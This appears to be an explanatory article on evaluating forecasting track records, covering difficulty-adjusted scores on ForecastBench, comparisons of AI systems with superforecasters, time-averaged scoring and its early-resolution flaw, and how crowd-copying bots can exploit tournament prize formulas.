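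Comparing forecasters in pairs produces many results that must then be combined. Researchers who evaluated forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States used this approach because modeling teams had started at different times and covered different states. For each pair of models, they divided one model's average error by the other's, using only the forecasts both had made. They then took the geometric mean of each model's ratios (ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 give 1) and divided it by the geometric mean for a simple baseline model. A result below 1 meant the model did better than the baseline.

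Ratios make sense for forecasts of deaths, because errors are naturally larger in California than in Wyoming. In the three-person example, A's error was 0.64 of B's and C's was 0.25 of B's, so C leads on ratios. C also leads on the plain average, but A leads on differences, and the two tie on standardized scores. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption about how an advantage on an easy question translates into one on a hard question.

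### Estimating difficulty and skill together

A two-way fixed-effects model makes the assumption explicit:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + random error

Least squares gives the effects that best fit all the scores. Only differences between forecasters matter, so B's effect can be set to zero. The question effects are then 0.25 and 0.04, and the forecaster effects are −0.09 for A and −0.03 for C. Lower is better, so A leads, with C 0.06 behind.

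With so few scores, this gives the same result as subtracting B's score. The model becomes useful when the forecasters on one question are stronger than those on another. Suppose superforecasters average 0.08 on one question and novices average 0.18 on a second. Subtracting each question's average would treat the first question as easier. But if both groups also answered some of the same questions, and the superforecasters scored 0.10 better on those, the model attributes the whole gap to the forecasters and rates the original two questions as equally hard.

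It can also compare forecasters with no questions in common, as long as a chain of shared questions connects them. If A overlaps only with B, B only with C, and C only with D, then A's estimated lead over D is the sum of A's lead over B, B's over C, and C's over D. If each of these has an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the sum is 0.017. If any link is missing, the scores can't be used to compare A with D.

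The forecasters who link the question sets must also keep the same skill throughout. A language model stops learning about the world when its training data ends, so it may forecast next year's events worse than this year's. A statistical model that assumes constant skill will attribute the decline to harder questions and give everyone who answered them undeserved credit. If the linking forecaster's score worsened by 0.01 because its skill declined, each forecaster who answered only the later questions would look 0.01 better than it is.

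The assumption that effects add up is a strong one. In the example, it implies that A would have scored 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 on the easy question. Brier scores can't be negative, so the easy question doesn't leave enough room for a lead of 0.09.

Item response models, which come from exam marking, relax that assumption. A common version gives each pupil an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which says how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones:

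chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When b = 0, a pupil of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly whatever a is. A pupil of ability 1 has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3. For forecasts, we can similarly model a forecaster's lead as skill multiplied by the question's discrimination. If the hard question in the example discriminates three times as strongly as the easy one, then A's lead of 0.09 and C's lead of 0.03 reflect the same skill.

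The drawback is that the model has to estimate several numbers for each question. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, which applies this approach to a test of forecasting ability, found that question characteristics stayed reasonably stable over a month. Because stable estimates of discrimination need larger samples, the analysis fixed discrimination at 1 for every question. Fitting such a model is feasible for a platform with thousands of forecasters, but not for someone comparing four advisers.

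### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, uses two of these methods. Its results are the best-known evidence on whether AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. Every two weeks it issues 500 new Yes/No questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series. One asked whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The two halves count equally, so the 57 market questions that had resolved for the superforecasters by August 2026 carry the same weight as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

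The benchmark at first ranked everyone by plain Brier scores. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, this stopped working once forecasters had answered different questions. In 2025 the institute therefore replaced it with an adjusted score:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − γ + average γ

Here γ is the question's difficulty. For a market question, it is the market's Brier score, (m − o)², where m is the price on the day forecasts were due. Say the price was 20%, a forecaster said 30%, and the event happened. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.49 is poor, but the market's was 0.64, so the difference is −0.15, which is excellent. For a dataset question, which has no market, γ is the question effect from a two-way fixed-effects model fitted to all the entrants' scores. Adding back the average γ only shifts everyone's score by the same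 amount, to put the numbers on a familiar scale.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that recomputes the leaderboard from the public data and code, describes several of the other rules. Entrants must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark enters 50% for any missing forecast. An entrant can therefore leave at most 25 blanks in a round of 500 questions, too few for selective answering to greatly improve an ordinary average. The benchmark drops models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data, which limits the problem of linking forecasters that get worse over time. New models appear only after 50 days, which is about how long Bastani and colleagues say a reliable estimate takes. Even then the estimate is not very stable. Dominus reports that, in the institute's analysis, about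 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

The institute also tested the adjustment in a simulation, where each forecaster's true skill is known. Dominus reports how well each score's ranking of forecasters agreed with their ranking by true skill, using the Spearman correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.91 for the adjusted score, 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a score that measures improvement over a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. These results are good support for adjusting, and for this adjustment over the alternatives, but weaker support for any particular ranking, because a simulation includes only the kinds of forecaster and question that its designers thought of.

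### The Brier Index and its moving scale

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

Someone who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The index is not strictly proper, because forecasters can raise their expected index by exaggerating. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − o|), so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects 58 for saying 70% and 70 for saying 100%. The post originally said that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers pointed out that this doesn't follow, and the institute published a correction on March 5.

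The problem shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, because an average over many questions varies much less. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions, the best report is very close to the honest one. ForecastBench grades each entrant on hundreds of questions.

The ranking can still depend on whether Brier scores are averaged before or after conversion to indices. Suppose X has a Brier score of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, and Y has 0.0961 on both. Y has the better average Brier score, 0.0961 against 0.10, but X has the better average index, 70 (from 80 and 60) against 69. ForecastBench avoids this reversal by averaging the Brier scores first. In April 2026, for example, the superforecasters' indices were 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions, and their overall index was 70.9, not the simple average of 72.1.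 Kevin Murphy's paper averages the indices and notes that doing so can change the ranking.

Another trap is comparing indices from different dates. The superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and their adjusted market score before adding back the average difficulty has been −0.0173 ever since. Dominus found that their published market index nevertheless fell from 80.3 on April 9 to 75.6 on August 10, 2026, a drop of 4.7 points. The cause is the average γ, which rose by 37% over those months as harder questions resolved:

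| | Average γ | Average γ − 0.0173 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9 | 0.0561 | 0.0388 | 80.3 |
| August 10 | 0.0768 | 0.0595 | 75.6 |

Every entrant's index shifts when the average γ changes, so indexes from the same day can be compared. But the superforecasters' April figure and an AI system's August figure are on different scales.

### When the advantage depends on the difficulty

Subtracting the market's Brier score in full assumes that if a question is harder for the market, it is harder for everyone by the same amount. That isn't true of someone who always says 50% and so always scores 0.25. On questions where the market correctly says 95%, the market averages 0.0475, so the person is worse by about 0.20. On questions where the market correctly says 50%, the two are tied. The person's adjusted score therefore depends entirely on which questions they got.

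Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts to measure how far real entrants depart from the assumption. When the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67, so forecasters score better relative to the market on harder questions, even without special knowledge of them.

The effect can be as large as the differences people care about. If a typical forecaster exactly matches the market on questions where the market's Brier score averages 0.05, the forecaster's score would rise from 0.05 to about 0.084 on questions where the market averages 0.10. The forecaster would then beat the market by 0.016, close to the superforecasters' edge of 0.017.

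Dominus also sorted the forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%, which is known before the outcome, and found the same pattern. The average forecaster does best against the market when the price is closest to 50%, and the gap between the extreme groups is 0.035.

This could have distorted the comparison between humans and AI systems, since the two answered different questions. Dominus reweighted the results as if the human questions had the same mix of prices as the full pool, and the superforecasters' score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The change was small because strong forecasters' advantage depends less on difficulty than average forecasters' does, and because the human set happened to have more mid-range prices and fewer near-certain ones in proportions that nearly cancel. The difference in prices therefore made almost no difference to the result, but the check does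 not cover other possible differences between the question sets, such as topic.

Anyone judging a track record can run a simpler version of this check by comparing forecasters on questions of similar difficulty. *Evolving with Open Worlds* sorts questions into easy, medium and hard bands by how uncertain the average forecast was, without using the outcome. If the hard band were instead made up of the questions the crowd got wrong, anyone who hedged toward 50% would look skilled in it. If one forecaster does better in every band, a different mix of easy and hard questions cannot explain the lead.

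### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In 2025 the superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models", and projected that AI would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty range from December 2025 to January 2028.

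In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large in the same direction if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

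High p-values like these mean only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. With less data, a real difference in accuracy is harder to detect. By the bound given earlier, two forecasters whose forecasts differ by 0.1 on each of 57 shared questions could finish with scores 0.026 apart and still be within two standard deviations of a tie, and the forecasters compared here did not even share questions. Dominus's 95% intervals for the two adjusted market scores largely overlap, at −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi and −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters.

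The institute listed most of the caveats itself. Its human forecasts date from 2024, and extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. The results may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which it said is more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to companies and governments and so has money at stake, objected strongly eight days later in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint was that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores were collected only once, in July 2024. It also said that the superforecasters behind those scores had worked largely alone, although teams do better, and had little chance to update their forecasts. It thought some of the market questions, like whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were little different from dataset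 questions. It added that nobody had shown whether the leading systems were forecasting or just copying market prices.

An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, raised a further problem that the adjustment cannot fix. The templates and data sources for the dataset questions are now public, so AI developers can build systems specifically for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024.

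The commercial interest is a reason to check these objections, and most of them are valid, but they apply to different claims. The fact that teams do better than individuals is a good argument against saying that AI matches the best humans can do, but not against the narrower claim that AI matches the median of superforecasters working alone, which is what ForecastBench measures. The age of the human scores is a problem for both claims.

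The age of the superforecasters' score matters most on market questions, because there the adjustment measures forecasters against market prices. The superforecasters' score is their lead over prices in July 2024, while Cassi's is its lead over prices in 2025 and 2026. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders now use AI, an equal lead today reflects more skill than it did in 2024, and the benchmark understates the AI systems' skill. If prices have become less accurate, the benchmark overstates it. More AI forecasts can't settle which is true, because the missing information is how superforecasters would do on today's questions.

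The institute said it would run a new superforecaster round in the fall of 2026. When Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", the ForecastBench evidence was still the July post.

A newer comparison needs no adjustment because humans and AI bots answered the same questions in the same period. Each season, ten professional forecasters compete against bots on Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' team beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would usually produce a larger gap (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. The new result is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench extrapolation. It also removes a point that Good Judgment cited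 in July as support, the professionals' large lead at Metaculus. In the individual ranking, though, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

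## Late answers and time-averaged scores

Forecasters who answered the same questions may still have answered them at different times, and whoever answered last usually had the easiest job. Suppose a question asks whether a share price that moves at random will be higher 100 days from now than it is today. The best possible forecaster looks at the current price and works out the odds. If that forecaster answers only once, the expected Brier score depends on the day:

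| Day of the answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.167 |
| 90 | 0.072 |
| 99 | 0.023 |

The forecaster has no more skill on day 99 than on day 0, but by then the price has usually drifted too far from its starting point to cross back in one more day. A record of day-99 answers therefore has less than a tenth of the error of a record of day-0 answers.

### Accuracy figures from the last hours

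Polymarket's reputation for accuracy rests partly on prices taken shortly before the answer was known. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reports 94% accuracy four hours before the event and 90% a month before. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.0581 twelve hours before resolution, across about 90,000 predictions. Both draw on the data scientist Alex McCullough, who calls any Brier score below 0.1 great.

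Such a threshold means little without a time horizon and a set of questions. A low Brier score may only reflect near-certain questions, and many questions are probably close to settled twelve hours before they resolve. For markets with more than $1 million in trading, the post gives a score of 0.0256 twelve hours before resolution and 0.0159 a full day before. Prices should become more accurate as resolution approaches, but the twelve-hour score is worse, so the two figures may cover different sets of markets.

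In two analyses of Polymarket, prices scored better closer to resolution. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, which uses data from April 2026, finds a Brier score of 0.042 thirty days before resolution and 0.025 one day before. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) looks at two groups of contracts whose prices were already informative a week ahead. Their average errors fell from 0.026 and 0.033 at seven days to 0.016 and 0.017 at one day. The paper uses the seven-day price as its main measure because prices on the last day may reflect traders closing their positions, or the reporting of the outcome, more than anyone's forecast.

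Which forecaster scores better can also depend on how long before resolution the forecasts are made. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots the Brier scores of markets and language models against the time left. Both improve as resolution approaches. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market is ahead in the final hours because it absorbs breaking news faster.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, separates the effect of the date from the effect of skill. Fifteen language models gave probabilities for 208 Yes/No questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. They answered without searching the web, so they had no information from after their training data ended (the cutoff). The average of the 15 models scored 0.266. The market's closing prices scored 0.098, which makes the models look 2.72 times worse. Douven then looked up the market price at each model's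 cutoff:

| Date of the market price | Market's Brier score | A model with that cutoff | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 0.232 | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.394 |
| September 2024 | 0.204 | GPT-5.4 | 0.347 |
| January 2025 | 0.142 | Gemini Pro | 0.292 |
| August 2025 | 0.132 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.273 |
| Closing price | 0.098 | | |

The same market on the same questions looks excellent at the close but barely better than a constant 50% forecast in December 2023. Part of that early weakness is artificial, because about 55 of the questions had no bets at the earliest cutoffs and Douven used their opening price, which is 50% by default.

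With the dates matched, the market still beat every model, by factors of 1.61 to 2.64. The factor for the models' average fell from 2.72 to 2.01, so the later date explains about a fifth of the original gap in scores. This is good evidence that those models weren't answering from memory, but weak evidence about current AI forecasters that search the news.

The matching is also only partial, because 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by the August 2025 cutoff, and for those the last price before the cutoff is the closing price. The whole rise from 0.098 to 0.132 must therefore come from the other 52 questions, on which the market's score was about 0.14 worse at the cutoff than at the close.

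### Scoring every day of a question

The usual remedy is a time-averaged score, which grades the forecast standing at every moment of a question's planned life. Metaculus explains its version with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster enters 40% on day 2, 70% on day 3 and 80% on day 5. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, so the 70% also counts on day 4. Each day gets a baseline score, on which a forecast of 50% earns zero:

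| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The zero for day 1 discourages waiting. Someone who entered 80% on day 1 and kept it would earn +68, but someone who entered it on day 5 would earn 68/5, or about +14. If the site averaged only over days with a standing forecast, the person who waited would get +68 and beat the forecaster in the table, who would get +33. Metaculus uses exact times, so an hour counts for 1/24 of a day.

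Coverage over time is the share of the time a question was open during which the forecaster had an active forecast, which is 80% in the example. An average of 50% across many questions can mean that the forecaster answered every question halfway through, or answered half of them on the first day and skipped the rest. The first forecaster may have been waiting for information and the second avoiding hard questions, so a useful record gives the share of questions answered separately from the coverage over time on those questions.

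Relative scores also reduce the gain from answering late, by comparing forecasts in effect at the same moment. A forecaster who starts on day 99 of the share-price question is scored against other people's forecasts as of day 99. But some of those forecasts will be old. If forty people said 50% on the first day and never updated, anyone who looks up the price on day 99 will easily beat them.

A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. Metaculus usually chooses the moment when it reveals the crowd forecast. Coverage is therefore either 100% or 0%, and later changes to the forecast don't affect the score.

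### The early-resolution flaw

Averaging a proper score over time can make it improper if the average stops when the question resolves. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the software behind Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. If a question planned for 100 days resolved after ten, the software averaged the score over only those ten days.

Their example is a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves No at the end of the year. Let q be the chance of Yes, and let f be the early period's share of the full period, here 2/52. The forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. There are two possible results:

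- If the event happens, the average covers only the two weeks, and the score is (1 − p)².
- If it doesn't happen, the score is p² for a fraction f of the year and 0 for the rest, which averages to fp².

The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)fp²

Lower is better, so the forecaster looks for the minimum. The slope with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)fp, and it equals zero at

**p\* = q / (q + (1 − q)f)**

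With q = 0.1 and f = 2/52, this gives 0.1/0.1346, or 74%. The honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, while the dishonest forecast of 74% has an expected score of 0.026.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. Dividing p\* by 1 − p\* gives q/(1 − q) × 1/f, so the flaw multiplies the forecaster's honest odds by 1/f. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The first two weeks decide the whole score if the event happens but only 1/26 of it otherwise, so the best report has odds of 26 to 9. The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter:

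| Early period as a share of the full period | Best report for someone who believes 10% |
|---|---|
| All of it | 10% |
| One half | 18% |
| One tenth | 53% |
| Two weeks in a year | 74% |
| One day in a year | 98% |

For a belief of 1% and an early period of one day in two years, the formula gives 88%. Sempere and Lawsen report 99.86%, but they entered the 1% as 1 instead of 0.01.

The flaw rewards starting with too high a probability on questions that can resolve early only as Yes, such as "Will the minister resign this year?", and too low a probability on questions that can resolve early only as No, such as "Will the minister stay all year?" Many questions about AI progress are of the first kind, because a model can pass a benchmark at any time before the deadline, but such a question can't resolve No until the deadline.

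Scoring the forecast that stood a fixed time before resolution would be an even worse rule for a tournament. If a question asked whether an event would happen by a deadline, and the tournament scored the forecast from 24 hours before resolution, an early forecast would count only if the event happened the next day. Forecasters would then do best to report 100% every day until the eve of the deadline. The market figures above use prices from some hours or days before resolution, but traders do not face this incentive, because their profit depends on the outcome and the price they paid.

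### Counting the days after the answer

The repair is to keep averaging over the whole planned period and to enter zero for every day after an early resolution. In the example, the Yes case now contributes f(1 − p)² instead of (1 − p)², and the expected score becomes

f × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

The bracket is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is lowest at p = q. The factor f doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting is again optimal. More generally, Metaculus explains that a question lasting a year is in effect 365 one-day questions, and the average is proper only if each day's weight is fixed in advance. Without the zeros, the early days would gain weight retroactively if the event happened.

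Metaculus calls this repair "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen call it *not* truncating the participation rate. Because the terms conflict, comparing platforms requires checking their formulas.

Users dislike the small scores that time-averaging can give to correct forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 90% when a one-year question opens, and the event happens two weeks later. The baseline score for 90% is +85, but the forecaster receives 85 × 2/52, or about +3. If the event had happened on the last day, the forecaster would have received the full +85. New users expressed surprise so often that Metaculus added an entry to its help page, "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

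The complaint is reasonable, since the record gives little credit for foreseeing events that come quickly, but the penalties for wrong forecasts shrink too. A forecaster who said 10% on the same question loses about 9 points instead of 232. A client who divides each score by the time the question was actually open, to make the small scores comparable, brings the flaw back.

Good Judgment already knew about the problem when Sempere and Lawsen contacted it. It cited an unpublished paper by Karvetski and others, and said it had raised the problem with IARPA, the U.S. intelligence research agency that sponsored the 2011–2015 tournament in which Good Judgment became known. Other participants voted not to correct the flaw. Good Judgment also said that the private platform its superforecasters use has a proper score.

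That answer is a better defense of the superforecasters' later records than of their selection, because the company recruits from its public site. It also leaves open whether the flaw rewarded a technique that helped Good Judgment win, pushing combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen show that it can. If an event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of the period and none afterwards, raising the early forecast from 60% to 75% improves the flawed score from 0.168 to 0.150. They guess that the overall effect was small, with a possible advantage of 10% to 20%, whereas Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team.

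### Forecasters who would rather be paid now

The repair assumes that forecasters value a point earned in five years as much as a point earned next week. But one forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell wrote, under a question about a U.S. antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook, that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would probably come only in five years, when they would no longer care.

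Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a preference for earlier scores makes every proper score improper when the event can happen at any time and forecasters receive the score as soon as it does. If a forecaster values a score that comes with an early Yes w times as much as one that comes with a late No, their best report multiplies their honest odds by w. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, w is 1.1 if a Yes would come almost at once and a No after a year, so a belief of 10% becomes a report of only 11%. If the No would come after 20 years, w is 6.7 and the report becomes 43%.

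Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters shift their reports in this way. They conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that the event comes early. Awarding every score on the planned closing date would equalize the wait, but a reward due in 20 years gives forecasters little reason to work hard today. Questions that resolve on a fixed date, such as those about next quarter's inflation, don't have the problem.

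### Which days should count most

Any set of daily weights keeps the score proper if the organizer fixes the weights before the question opens and does not change them afterwards. The choice still affects who looks skilled. Suppose a ten-day question resolves Yes. One forecaster says 10% for five days and then 90%, and another does the opposite:

| Weights | Wrong early, right late | Right early, wrong late |
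|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Falling from 10 on day 1 to 1 on day 10 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Rising from 1 on day 1 to 10 on day 10 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Day 3 only | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Equal weights suit a platform whose readers may look at any time. Metaculus gives this reason for time averaging, saying it aims to provide accurate forecasts in real time. If a client will act on the first answer and cannot undo the decision, weights that fall over time are a better fit. Some Metaculus tournaments favor early forecasts in this way, with coverage during the opening days, while the crowd forecast is still hidden, counting for half or all of the total.

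Scoring forecasts at a single fixed moment is simplest when everyone answers at once, as in the writer Scott Alexander's annual contest, which scores forecasts made shortly after it opens. Metaculus has also considered ranking people by the forecast they had in place when a question was 10% of the way through its life. Either way, forecasters don't have to keep returning to the question, and the scored forecast comes long before the answer. The moment must be based on the question's planned life, because its actual life depends on the outcome. The score doesn't measure how well forecasters respond to news.

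Schuler and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen favor giving later days more weight. In a 2020 note, they objected to the Cultivate Labs score, which counts days without a forecast as zero relative to the crowd. Under that score, someone who is wrong for two days is penalized more than someone who is equally wrong but only on the second day. They think the second person should rank lower, having had more information. The objection is weaker if the aim is to help readers, since the first person misled them for longer.

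In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a family of time-weighted Brier scores. In the version they recommend, day 1 has weight 1, day 2 has weight 2, and so on. A day without a forecast scores 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast, instead of the maximum error proposed in the 2020 note. They argue that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first, because a forecaster with insight would have stayed right as the evidence improved.

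One simulation study tested the scores on tournaments with 200 forecasters and ten 90-day questions. Each forecaster had a known level of skill, and some started late, either to wait for information or for other reasons. Across 16 setups with 1,000 runs each, the ordinary average, which counts only days with a forecast, tracked skill worst. The scores that also accounted for days without a forecast all did better and differed little from one another on average, but the linear and square-root weights gave steadier results from run to run.

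This advantage depended on an assumption that skilled forecasters tend to start earlier. When Schuler and colleagues removed the links between skill and the forecasters' other traits, the time-weighted scores no longer did better than the other scores.

They also applied the scores to real forecasts from the IARPA tournament, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 people on 498 questions. The ordinary Brier average agreed only moderately with the scores that accounted for absent days. The associations were 0.63 to 0.69, where 1 means that two scores move together one for one. The scores that accounted for absent days agreed almost perfectly with each other, at 0.94 to 1.00. Equal weights with 0.25 for absent days gave nearly the same result as linear weights (0.99). In these data, the treatment of absent days mattered much more than the shape of the weights.

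In the tournament, taking a short course in probability and being on a team each improved forecasts slightly on the ordinary Brier average, but neither had a detectable effect on the scores that counted absent days. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and team meetings take time and so delay forecasters' answers.

They recommend linear weights mainly because superforecasters stand out most on that score. This is fairly weak support, since superforecasters may also have been more active, and forecasters lose points for every day they are absent. Another problem is that the formula averages over the days on which a question "was forecastable". If that means the days it stayed open, the early-resolution flaw returns, and rising weights make it worse. In the two-week example, the early period would carry only about 1/650 of the weight in a full year, and a forecaster who believed the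 probability was 10% would get the best expected score by reporting about 99%. The simulation could not have revealed this, because every question ran its full 90 days.

### What time averaging costs

Time averaging rewards constant attention as well as judgment. Suppose two people correctly give an event a 30% chance of happening within a year, and it is equally likely to happen at any time. One lowers the forecast steadily as the year passes without the event, and the other forgets about the question and leaves the forecast at 30%. If the event does not happen that year, the first person's Brier score averages 0.033 and the second's averages 0.09. The second score is almost three times as bad, although both people judged the question equally well and no news arrived. Metaculus acknowledges that this effect makes judgment harder to measure under its system.

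A program can keep its forecasts up to date with much less effort than a person with a job, so a time average favors an AI adviser. But programs do not always update. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents. The agents forecast 330 questions and could revise their answers each day. In early runs, models from DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then went through the remaining days without revising them, so the researchers had to add instructions encouraging updates. GLM 5.1 was the least overconfident model when it was wrong, yet it performed poorly because it made the fewest updates. A time-averaged record of such a system partly reflects its instructions, and a client who runs the same model with different instructions may get different results.

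Scoring absent days as zero works only if zero is a sensible score for not forecasting. On the Metaculus baseline score, zero is the value of a 50% forecast, and on the peer score it is the average forecaster's result. On a raw Brier or log score, zero is the best possible score, so a platform that entered zero for absent days would give a perfect score to someone who never forecast. An absolute Brier average therefore needs a penalty, such as 0.25, for each day before the first forecast. Days after an early resolution can still be scored as zero because they are the same for everyone.

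Even when a score sensibly gives zero for making no forecast, weak forecasters can do better by not forecasting. FutureSim's score gives 1 for a fully confident correct answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for putting all the probability on wrong answers. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is never below zero, so a negative average over many questions is a sign of overconfidence. Of the models Goel and colleagues tested, only GPT 5.5 started above zero. The open-weight models, when run in their standard software, were still below zero at the end, so they would have ranked below an agent that never made a forecast.

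## Copying the crowd

A program can build a record that looks very good, without any subject knowledge, by copying the crowd forecast on every question and updating its entry whenever the crowd moves. How good the record looks depends mainly on whether the score compares the program with the other forecasters or with the crowd forecast itself.

### Why the average beats the average forecaster

Suppose two people forecast 5% and 15%, the crowd forecast is their average of 10%, and the true chance is 5%. The first person's expected Brier score is 0.0475 and the second's is 0.0575, so they average 0.0525. Someone who copies the crowd's 10% has an expected score of 0.05, which is worse than the score of the person who was right but better than the two people's average.

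Sempere and Lawsen prove that this always happens, because the Brier score is convex: its curve bends upward, so the score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the scores. A little algebra also gives the size of the gain. If the forecasts are p₁, p₂ and so on, their average is c and the outcome is o, then

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (c − o)² + average of (pᵢ − c)²

The cross term drops out because the gaps pᵢ − c add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which cannot be negative. The copier therefore beats the average forecaster by exactly the variance, whichever way the question resolves. In the example, both forecasts are 5 points from the average, so the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, the difference between 0.0525 and 0.05.

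The same argument works for the log score. In the example, the copier's peer score is +0.15 if the event does not happen and +14.4 if it does.

Many platforms publish the median forecast instead of the average. Unlike the average, the median can get a worse Brier score than the forecasters' mean score. If three people say 10%, 10% and 70% and the event happens, the median scores 0.81, while the three people's scores average 0.57 (lower is better). The median still usually does well. Metaculus, whose crowd forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, explains that this forecast has a positive peer score because it is less noisy and less biased than most of the individual forecasters and updates more often.

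### Scores and prizes that pay a copier

A sum of scores relative to the other forecasters therefore rewards copying the crowd. If forecasts typically spread about 15 percentage points around their average, someone who copies that average gains 0.0225 per question, or 4.5 over 200 questions. That can exceed the total of an expert who has a much larger lead per question but answers fewer questions.

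In 2021, Metaculus still ranked people by points that rewarded forecasting on many questions. Sempere and Lawsen reported that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median forecast without thinking. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the crowd.

If forecasters are scored against the crowd forecast itself, someone who copies it gets (c − o)² − (c − o)², which is zero on every question. The software behind Good Judgment Open comes close to this, because it compares each person's Brier score with the median score. For a given outcome, the Brier score only rises or only falls as the forecast increases, so with an odd number of forecasters the median forecast gets the median score, and anyone who copies it gets zero. Sempere and Lawsen's proof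 assumes a comparison with the average score, which is more favorable to copiers.

A score of zero can still win money if the prize formula allows it. As Metaculus (2022) explained in a post on tournament scoring, its tournaments then compared each forecast with the median, but each person's share of the prizes was proportional to

coverage × e^(total score)

A copier with a total of zero and full coverage gets e⁰, or 1, while everyone who did worse than the median gets less. In the Trade Signal Tournament, a median-copying bot would have finished first and won about 15% of the prize pool. If its owner had shared it with ten friends, their bots would almost certainly have won most of the money.

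Metaculus' main remedy was a hidden period, a stretch at the start of each question when forecasters cannot see the crowd forecast. The post works through an invented tournament with three questions, three human forecasters, a median-copying bot and $1,000 in prizes:

| | Total score | Prize if coverage counts on every day | Prize if coverage counts only in the hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | $108 | $149 |
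| B | 1.85 | $779 | $799 |
| C | −0.89 | $45 | $52 |
| Bot | 0 | $68 | $0 |

The bot copies the median, so it can't start until the median appears. If coverage counts only while the median is hidden, the bot wins no prize. If coverage also counts afterward, the bot earns more than C, who thought about the questions and got them wrong.

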